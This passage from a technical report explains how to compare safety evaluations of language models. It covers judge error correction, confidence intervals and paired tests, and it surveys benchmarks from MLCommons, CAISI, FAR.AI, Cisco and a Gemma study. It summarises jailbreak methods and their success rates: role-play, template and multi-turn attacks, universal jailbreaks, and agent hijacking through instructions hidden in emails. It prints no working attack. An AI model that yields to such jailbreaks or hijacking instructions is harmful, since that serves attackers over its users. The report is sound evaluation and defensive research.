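Model B looks 14 points less safe, although the two are equally safe. With 500 prompts per model, this false difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it would appear statistically reliable. Using 5,000 prompts would shrink the margin to about 2 points and make the false difference look even more convincing.

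Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

False positives accumulate over many responses per goal, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would report a success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 responses each, even if every response was safe. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. The total could be much lower if the judge always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of response, so an evaluator should check the judge on the whole procedure as well as on single responses.

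### Correcting a rate for judge error

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates. The estimator works only if the judge's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate, meaning that the judge does better than chance.

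In the example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for model B, so the false difference disappears. The evaluator must first estimate the error rates from a calibration set of hand-labelled responses. This takes a lot of work, because estimating a false-positive rate of 20% to within 5 points requires about 250 safe responses, and the evaluator needs a separate set for each model.

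Using one set of error rates for every model saves work but can make the comparison worse. If the evaluator averaged the error rates for models A and B, it would use a true-positive rate of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.23. The corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, and the false difference would grow from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem in real data. Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were right, so the test measured accuracy rather than safety, but the same formula applies. A positive difference means Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B.

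| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction produced a high-confidence result that the better model was much worse. Separate error rates avoided that mistake but produced an interval too wide to be useful. The judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers, with a difference of only 0.09 between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Because the correction divides by that difference, it magnified any error in the other numbers about eleven times.

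Fiedler recommends checking this difference for each model before attempting a correction. The evaluator needs a better judge if the difference is close to zero, and shared error rates aren't justified if it varies between models. Passing both checks still doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's quality didn't differ detectably between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

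Another method, PPI++, did better in Fiedler's tests. It starts with the human labels for each model and adjusts the result using the judge's verdicts on a larger set, giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. None of the methods could fully correct for such a poor judge.

### When the calibration set doesn't match the test

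The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which covers eight open-weight models, shows why error rates from one collection of responses may not apply to another. Maple and colleagues chose their judge partly because it missed few violating responses, a mistake they considered more dangerous than flagging safe ones. They report that it missed 16.4% of the violating responses in their human-labelled data and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses to jailbreak prompts in the benchmark, but it flagged 18.65%.

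These numbers can't all describe the same mix of responses. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses in the benchmark, it would report an average rate of 37.9% even if no model ever broke the policy. Any real violations would push the rate higher still, because the judge catches most of them. The correction formula gives an impossible result:

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −42%

The judge's false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the calibration responses. If it caught 83.6% of violations in both sets, its false-positive rate on the benchmark was at most 18.65%, less than half the rate on the calibration responses. For plain requests about violent crime, it flagged only 1.56% of responses.

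The most likely explanation is that the calibration set had a larger share of safe responses that were hard to judge. It contained 859 responses based on 15 prompts, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and included two attacks missing from the calibration set. A false-positive rate averages over different kinds of safe response, so it changes with their proportions. Suppose a judge flags 2% of flat refusals and 50% of other safe responses, such as those that discuss the topic without giving harmful help. Its false-positive rate is 38% if a quarter of the safe responses are flat refusals, but about 12% if four-fifths are.

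The same effect could distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each break the policy in 5% of their responses, and the judge catches 84% of those violations. If the first model's safe responses are mostly flat refusals and the second's mostly aren't, in the proportions above, the judge would report violation rates of 15% and 40%. The second model would look far more dangerous because it gave safe answers where the first refused.

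Maple and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise and acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between models. They consider the judge stable enough to rank models, which is reasonable only if its errors are similar across models. To check this, they would need the judge's error rate for each model, measured on responses in the same proportions as the benchmark's.

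### Confidence intervals

Sampling error is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on the number of prompts. For a violation rate p measured on n independent prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If evaluators repeated the test many times with new prompts from the same population, about 95% of these intervals would contain the population's rate, which still includes any judge error. At a violation rate of 5%, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 prompts, 1.9 with 500 and 1 with 2,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

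The formula fails when the judge finds no violations, because it gives a margin of zero. An alternative is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. MLCommons uses 24 prompts for each category of harm, so a model with no violations on the plain prompts in one category could still have a true violation rate of up to about 13%. If the judge also missed 16% of violations, the limit would rise to about 15%. A limit of 1% would require 300 prompts without a violation.

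To compare two models, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their rates. If model A has a violation rate of 6% and model B has 4%, on separate sets of 500 prompts, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 2.7 points

The difference is therefore 2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The data are consistent with A being nearly 5 points worse, or with B being slightly worse, so they don't reliably show which model is safer. If the true rates were 6% and 4%, the evaluator would need about 1,900 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

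Whether two models' intervals overlap does not reliably show whether their rates differ. With 500 prompts each, rates of 7% and 4% have overlapping intervals of 4.8–9.2% and 2.3–5.7%, but the interval for the difference is 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, which excludes zero.

These calculations treat every response as independent, which is often wrong in jailbreak tests. Bin Safi created each set of 900 prompts by combining 100 harmful requests with nine attacks. If a model's response depended only on the request, the 900 responses would contain no more information than 100, and the correct margin would be three times as wide. The true margin is probably between these two. Bin Safi accounted for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups of related responses at random, recalculates the rate and measures how much it varies.

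A bootstrap can also test whether a ranking is stable. Zhou and colleagues resampled their 600 replies 2,000 times and checked which of the four models ranked safest each time. For six of the seven language-model judges, the original winner stayed first in only 39% to 85% of the samples. The models' violation rates were so close that the ranking depended partly on which replies were in the set.

Judges can add random error by giving different verdicts on the same response. When Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times on the responses from Qwen2.5 7B, the verdicts differed on 12.1% of them. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the overall compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. In a category with only 20 or 30 responses, a few changed verdicts could shift the rate much more.

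### Paired comparison on the same prompts

If both models answer the same 500 prompts, the evaluator can often detect a smaller difference with McNemar's test, the paired test that OpenAI used to compare versions of its own model. The test leaves out prompts on which both models got the same verdict, because a prompt that is hard or easy for both doesn't help show which one is safer.

Both columns in this invented example describe violation rates of 6% for model A and 4% for model B.

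| Result on 500 prompts | Mostly the same failures | Mostly different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both models break the policy | 18 | 5 |
| Only A breaks it | 12 | 25 |
| Only B breaks it | 2 | 15 |
| Neither breaks it | 468 | 455 |
| p-value | 0.013 | 0.15 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if each model were equally likely to be the one that failed. A split of 12 to 2 would be unusual, so B is probably safer on requests like these, but a split of 25 to 15 could easily happen by chance. Published rates of 6% and 4% are consistent with either split, even if the two developers used the same 500 prompts.

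Zhou and colleagues used the same test to check how framing affects judges. After they added the most effective text, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 verdicts from unsafe to safe and only 2 from safe to unsafe, a split that can't plausibly be due to chance.

A paired test doesn't correct for judge error. If the judge wrongly flags more of A's safe responses than B's, those mistakes go into the "only A" row and can produce a very small p-value. The evaluator should therefore hand-check a sample of the prompts on which the models differ, since those prompts determine the result.

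### Testing many categories at once

Developers often report violation rates for ten or more categories, and the largest gap between two models may be due to chance. A common rule is to call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. With 20 independent categories and two equally safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

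The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then loosens the limit for each p-value that follows, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. In this invented example with four categories, the limits are 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05.

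| Category | p-value | Holm limit | Significant without correction | Significant with Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | 0.030 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| Privacy | 0.200 | 0.05 | No | No |

Bonferroni would have kept only the result for hate, because its limit stays at 0.0125 for every category.

The correction can make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues tested nine framing texts on each of eight judges, for 72 combinations. Seventeen had p-values below 0.05, but only eight remained significant after they applied Holm's method to the nine tests for each judge.

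The models may still differ in safety in a category that fails the test. With 24 prompts per category, the test would usually miss even a true difference of 10 points. An evaluator who cares most about one category, such as self-harm, can choose it before seeing the results and give it more prompts. The result for that category then needs no correction for testing the others, as long as the evaluator presents any gaps found elsewhere as something to check in a new test.

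## Testing several model families under one protocol

Anyone with enough computing power can download two open-weight models and run them on the same prompts, even if their developers' reports can't be compared. Rival developers, non-profits, security companies and a US government agency have done this for many popular models. A common protocol removes most accidental differences between two figures. But someone still has to choose the prompts, attacks, settings and judge, and those choices can favour some models.

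### Developers that test their rivals

For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 evaluated other developers' models on its own suite of public safety tests. The models' scores differed by up to 15 points on Ai2's version of StrongREJECT but hardly at all on ToxiGen, so a ranking based on the average of the two would depend almost entirely on StrongREJECT.

Choosing the suite therefore gives a developer an advantage, even if it runs every test fairly. Suppose its model scores 98 on hate, 95 on self-harm and 80 on jailbreaks, where higher is safer, and a rival scores 97, 87 and 92. The rival leads by 1 point on average. If the developer leaves out jailbreaks, its model leads by 4.5 points. This can happen without intent to mislead, because developers tend to test for the problems they have worked on, and their models do best on those.

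The evaluations of DeepSeek V4 show how much the choice of tests can matter, although these tests measured ability, not safety. DeepSeek's technical report indicated that V4 was competitive with the leading US models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran benchmarks that weren't in that report, and V4 did worse on some of them, according to NIST. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look weak.

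A developer also knows its own model better than its rivals' models, so it will notice if its own chat template is missing but may mistake a rival model's missing template for poor safety training.

### AILuminate's prompts and judges

Outside organisations have less reason to favour one model. MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes people from universities and companies, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its first full version, which tests general-purpose chatbots with single prompts in 12 hazard categories:

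- **Physical hazards**, such as violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm.
- **Non-physical hazards**, such as defamation, hate, privacy violations and theft of intellectual property.
- **Contextual hazards**, which depend on the situation, such as legal or medical advice.

AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports. About half form a public practice set, which developers can use to find and fix problems. MLCommons keeps the rest private as an official test set. A model that has only memorised safe answers to the practice prompts should do worse on the official ones.

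MLCommons judges the responses with an ensemble, a group of language models that it trained for the task and whose verdicts it combines. People check a small share of the responses. Each chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Grades are easier to understand than percentages, but they hide differences between models with the same grade.

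### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A good AILuminate grade doesn't show how a model will respond to jailbreaks. MLCommons built a second benchmark to measure that, and Maple and colleagues reported the results of version 1.0 in 2026. They tested eight open-weight models:

- **Small:** Gemma 3n E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen2.5 7B.
- **Large:** DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

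The researchers chose the models by a fixed rule, which prevents testers from picking models that suit a conclusion. They started with the general-purpose chat models that one hosting company offered, ranked those in each size class by recent downloads, and took at most one per developer. They left out closed models partly because some companies' terms may forbid adversarial testing.

The 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, came from AILuminate's practice set. Maple and colleagues first ran the practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then favoured prompts that most of the models had answered safely, so that they could test whether a jailbreak made those answers unsafe. Two reviewers made the final choice. Each chosen prompt had therefore drawn unsafe answers from at least 17% of the screening models, yet the eight tested models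 gave unsafe answers only 11% of the time. The tested models may be safer, or some of the unsafe verdicts in the screening may have occurred by chance.

Each model got every request in plain form and again inside jailbreaks. The benchmark compares the two results with a measure called the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

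The average violation rate rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase varied greatly between hazards.

| Hazard | Resilience Gap | Violations, plain requests | Violations, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
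| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Models refused plain requests about violent crime almost every time, with 3 violations in 192 responses. Under jailbreak attacks, they did about as badly on violent crime as on most other hazards. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks disguised the requests too well for the models to detect. The judge's high error rate could also produce this pattern, because wrongly flagging safe but oddly formatted responses would raise violation rates in every category to a similar level.

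The type of attack affected the success rate more than the hazard did. Role-play and template attacks averaged a 35.7% success rate, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format averaged 32.8%. Encoded text, direct attempts to override the model's instructions and small wording changes had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests.

### Models that did better under attack

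Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they broke the policy less often under attack than when they were not attacked. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 3.3 points. The three small models averaged about 21 points, so the five large ones must have averaged close to zero.

This doesn't establish that large models resist jailbreaks better. Gemma 4 31B is on the boundary between the two size classes, and moving it to the small class would reduce that class's average gap from 21 points to less than 16. Qwen2.5 7B's gap may also be too large, because the researchers used that model to generate one of the attacks and to tune the others.

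A negative gap may mean that the model didn't understand the altered prompt, that the judge didn't understand the answer, or that the model recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. General resistance to jailbreaks is unlikely to explain the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, warns in *Security Stress Test* that people can reuse one fixed jailbreak text on that model for many different harmful questions.

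The Resilience Gap also measures only how much a model's violation rate changes under attack. If one model's rate falls from 30% to 28% and another's rises from 2% to 5%, the first has the better gap but violates far more often with or without the attack. Readers therefore also need at least one of the two violation rates.

### How the grades work

MLCommons bases its grades on the violation rate instead of the gap. It divides each model's rate by that of a reference model:

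relative score = model's violation rate / reference model's violation rate

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

The reference is the small model with the second-lowest violation rate on plain requests. A grade therefore depends partly on which small models are in the test. A model with a 14% violation rate would get a Fair if the reference model's rate were 8%, but a Good if it were 16%.

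Maple and colleagues hope that dividing by a reference rate will cancel out some of the judge's errors. This helps if the judge misses the same share of every model's violations, because the ratio doesn't change. But false alarms push every ratio towards 1. Suppose a model has a true violation rate of 2% and the reference has 8%, a ratio of 0.25. With a judge that catches 84% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, the measured rates would be about 11.5% and 15.9%, a ratio of 0.72, and the model would be graded Good instead of Very Good.

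The 264 plain requests are too few to confirm the 0.1% violation rate required for the top grade, Excellent. A single violation is a rate of 0.4%, so a model must have none to earn the grade on these requests. Even then, its true violation rate could be as high as about 1.1%.

Grades and gaps from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a large improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The small models in version 1.0 had about the same average gap as the models in version 0.5.

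### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of NIST, has published at least five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, by Just Security's count. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

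TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the US models, whereas an average could hide a weak one. The only US model in the group with open weights is gpt-oss. If the range includes it, releasing a model's weights doesn't by itself explain DeepSeek's result.

CAISI isn't neutral between American and Chinese companies. It is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". That is a reason to examine how CAISI chose the tests and the reference models, but small biases in the design can't explain a gap of 86 points.

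CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a wider set of tests. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several closed US models. Some tests measured agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document trick a model into working for an attacker.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, plain and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
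| Building software exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns, without malicious wording | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Plain and with a public jailbreak | Answered fewer than the other Chinese models but far more than the US ones |
| Agent hijacking, public attacks | Best of 31 attacks for each model and task | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking, tailored attacks | Software searches for attacks on each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models but less long than closed US ones |

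Read separately, the first two rows would lead to opposite conclusions. GLM-5.2 refused requests that sounded malicious but helped with exploits when nobody stated a bad purpose. A violation rate based only on openly harmful requests would miss that help with exploits, which may matter more to someone worried about cyberattacks.

CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to cyber requests less detailed, so an attacker might have gained little even when the jailbreak got past a refusal.

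CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own servers and added no filters to any of the Chinese models, while the closed models had their developers' usual filters. The comparison with US models therefore reflects how people would use each model, but it can't show which developer did better safety training. CAISI adds that its results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model, because users can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

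### Longer conversations and larger searches for jailbreaks

A ranking of models based on single-prompt attacks may not hold for multi-turn attacks. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's security researchers attacked eight open-weight models with single prompts and multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often. Because the increase varied so much between models, a developer that publishes only single-prompt results could rank several places higher than it would under multi-turn testing.

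Cisco's choice of models also shows why comparing model families requires models of similar size. It tested a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion, so a difference between their results is weak evidence of whether Google or Meta makes safer models.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works repeatedly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

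Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the jailbreaks in three stages. A jailbreak had to work on at least half of 8 requests in one area of harm, then on at least half of 24 new ones. If it then worked on at least 75% of the full set of 72, they called it universal. The early stages reject few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works 75% of the time would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

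The table gives their results from July 2026. The lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
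| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The models ranked in the same order in both searches, but Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search and only 1.7 times as many in the expert search. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

The leaderboard includes only closed models, so it can't help anyone choose between open-weight families. Its method would also work on open-weight models, and Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to write many of their harmful requests. But the cost of a jailbreak would be a less useful measure for an open-weight model, since an attacker could retrain the model instead of searching for a prompt.

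The leaderboard's protocol wasn't identical for every model. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Grok and Gemini ran at a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. The difference therefore doesn't weaken the ranking, since it should have put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that came out best, at a disadvantage.

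### Four generations of Gemma

Outside tests can also check whether a model family is getting safer. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested one model from each of the four Gemma generations. Software started with 400 HarmBench requests and repeatedly altered and combined attacks, keeping the most successful one of each type. The attack success rate is the share of the attacks it kept that produced a harmful answer.

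The search tailored its attacks to each model, so the four models received different prompts under the same procedure. Mitra ran the search three times per model and also sent the 400 requests unaltered. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Measure | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, unaltered requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
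| Attack success rate after the search | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 12.3% ± 4.2 |
| Attacks not refused after the search | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Attack success rate, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Attack success rate, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 did worst on all three overall measures. Its attack success rate was higher in every run than in any run of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Even so, three runs per model are too few to show a statistically significant difference between two models. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits are as extreme as the one Mitra found, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10.

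The unaltered requests provide better statistical evidence, although Mitra ran them only once. Gemma 3's rate of harmful answers on the 400 requests was 6.1 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Chance in the choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The judge is a bigger concern. Mitra used Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts in a sample. The same judge found no compliant answers among Bin Safi's 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B. The two researchers used different instructions and attacks, but such different results with the same judge and tested model are a reason for caution.

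The definition of success also affected the rates. The first version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made the rates two to three times as high. Mitra changed the definition in November 2026, and the order of Gemma 2, 3 and 4 stayed the same.

These results agree with Google DeepMind's statement that Gemma 4 improved on Gemma 3, but much of that improvement may have been a recovery from an unusually weak Gemma 3. Gemma 4's attack success rate was 21 points lower than Gemma 3's but only 7 points lower than Gemma 2's. Gemma 4 still did badly on misinformation, which isn't among the five kinds of content that Google DeepMind lists in its safety results.

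It is less clear that the generation itself caused these differences, because each model was also larger than the one before, and Gemma 3 was the first of the four that could process images. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted the earlier safety training, but a change in the training data could also explain the result.

### Whether models keep their order

Few open-weight models appear in several of these tests. The table lists four that do, along with a comparison by Ubicloud, a hosting company that ran several publicly available safety benchmarks.

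| Model | Maple and colleagues | CAISI | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fewer violations under attack | Answered more biology questions than GLM-5.2 | Ubicloud: average of 78.9, against 93.6 for Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fewer violations under attack | Answered more biology questions than GLM-5.2 | Ubicloud: within 1.4 points of a Claude model; Weidener and colleagues: refused 94.6% of protein-design requests |
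| Gemma 4 31B | Fewer violations under attack | Not in the safeguard tests | Mitra: lowest attack success rate of four Gemma models |
| gpt-oss | 3.3 points more violations under attack (120b) | In the US group that answered 8% of jailbroken requests in 2025 | Cisco: one of eight models attacked (20b) |

The models rank differently from one evaluation to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored similarly in the MLCommons results, but Kimi did much better in Ubicloud's. DeepSeek V4 Pro also looks more robust than gpt-oss-120b by the Resilience Gap, whereas CAISI had found earlier DeepSeek models far easier to jailbreak than the group of US models that included gpt-oss. DeepSeek may have improved its safety training since then, but the tests also combine attacks differently.

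MLCommons averages the results of 11 attacks, while CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment reports the result of the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. These methods can rank the same models differently. Suppose ten attacks never succeed against one model and an eleventh always does. Its average attack success rate is 9%, but its rate under the most effective attack is 100%. If each of the 11 attacks succeeds 20% of the time against a second model, its rate is 20% on both measures, which is worse than the first model's average but much better than its rate under the most effective attack.

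Kimi K2.6's results on biology are harder to reconcile. The model refused about 95% of Weidener and colleagues' dual-use requests about protein design, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused all of them. But in CAISI's test, the Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the US models did. The two tests used different questions. Weidener and colleagues also used a hosted service that may have had its own filter, whereas CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models. Sending the same questions to both the hosted service and the downloaded weights would show how much of the disagreement comes from filtering.

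## What comparable and independent safety reporting would require

Nobody can find out why two tests disagree without knowing exactly what each evaluator did. A developer already has most of this information when its own test ends, so publishing it takes little extra work.

### The minimum a developer should publish

The table is a completed report for an invented open-weight model, Linden 12B. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

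| Entry | Linden 12B | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Version 1.2, 16-bit weights, run on the developer's own servers, November 3–5, 2026 | A compressed or hosted copy may behave differently |
| Content policy | Eight categories, full text attached | One policy may forbid an answer that another allows |
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 internal prompts, 125 per category, English, single-turn; 40 samples attached | The mix, language and difficulty all affect the rate |
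| Origin of the prompts | Staff wrote them before running any model and kept them out of training | Prompts that one model has already failed make that model look worse |
| Settings | Own chat template, no system prompt, reasoning on, temperature 0.7, limit of 8,000 tokens, no filters | Each setting can change the rate |
| Judge | A named open-weight model, rubric attached; reads final answers only | Readers can use the same judge on another model |
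| Judge error | Catches 82% of violations, wrongly flags 1.5% of safe answers | Judge errors can favour one model |
| Violation rate | 70 of 1,000 flagged, 7.0% (5.4–8.6%); corrected for judge error, 6.8% (5.0–8.6%) | Counts let readers calculate their own intervals |
| Missing answers | 3 of 1,000, counted as safe | Another developer may leave them out |
| False-refusal rate | 500 acceptable prompts: 45 full refusals, 9.0% (6.5–11.5%); 65 with partial refusals, 13.0% (10.1–15.9%) | A low violation rate may come from refusing too much |
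| Attack success rate | Role-play attack, 200 goals, 10 responses per goal: 58 successes, 29.0% (22.7–35.3%); same requests unaltered: 16 successes, 8.0% (4.2–11.8%) | The gap is what the attack adds at the same response budget |
| Reference model | A named open-weight model, same prompts, settings and judge: 120 of 1,000 flagged, 12.0% (10.0–14.0%) | It gives an idea of how hard the prompts are |
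| Verdicts | A file with both models' verdicts on every prompt, without the prompt text | Readers can run a paired test |

A toxicity score needs similar entries, plus the classifier's version, the cutoff and the number of continuations per prompt. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues would add a written threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals the prompts represent, and what resources and information the attacker has.

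Measuring the judge's error rates takes the most work. In this example, people read all 70 flagged answers and found that 56 were violations. They also read a random 310 of the 930 unflagged answers and found 4 violations, which suggests about 12 among all 930. The corrected total is therefore about 68 violations, of which the judge caught 56, or 82%. It wrongly flagged 14 of the 932 safe answers, or 1.5%. These error rates come from Linden's own answers to the test, so the calibration set matches the test. Labelling all 380 answers would take 19 hours at three minutes each.

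Much of this list matches *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance recommends recording the model version, provider, prompt templates and settings, and keeping full logs of both the model and the automated judge. It also recommends checking the judge's ratings against people's on a representative sample and reporting uncertainty.

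According to the guidance, an especially common and consequential mistake in measuring capabilities is choosing settings on the same data used for the final result. The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests five system prompts on 200 harmful requests, and each prompt has a true violation rate of 7%. If the results vary independently, the lowest measured rate will be about 5% on average. The developer should choose the system prompt using one set of requests and report the violation rate on another.

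### Full disclosure, a shared reference model or an outside test

Two developers can each explain fully how they got their figures and still have used different tests. Developers and testers can make the figures comparable in three ways.

| Route | Main cost | What becomes comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of internal tests | The prompts become public, so others can train on them or misuse them | Any models that someone reruns on the published tests |
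| Internal tests plus a shared reference model | One extra model run per test | Each model's rate relative to the reference, if both tests rank models alike |
| Outside common-protocol test | New prompts, a judge, human labels and staff | Every model in the test, on that tester's prompts |

Full disclosure means publishing every prompt, the policy, the judge and the responses. Anyone could then run both models on both tests, although the two published rates would still not be comparable. Running a thousand prompts through open-weight models takes little compute. The developer that wrote a test may still have an advantage on it.

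Two developers can compare their models' violation rates while keeping their test prompts private by using a shared reference model. They agree on one open-weight model, and each developer runs that model on their own test, with the same settings and judge they use for their own model. Each developer then divides their own model's violation rate by the reference model's rate to adjust for differences in difficulty between the tests.

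In this invented example, the figures in italics are unpublished because neither developer has the other's prompts. The last two columns show two possibilities for developer B's test.

| Model | Developer A's test | Developer B's test, same ranking | Developer B's test, different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | *15%* | *27%* |
| Model B | *9%* | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Reference | 12% | 30% | 30% |

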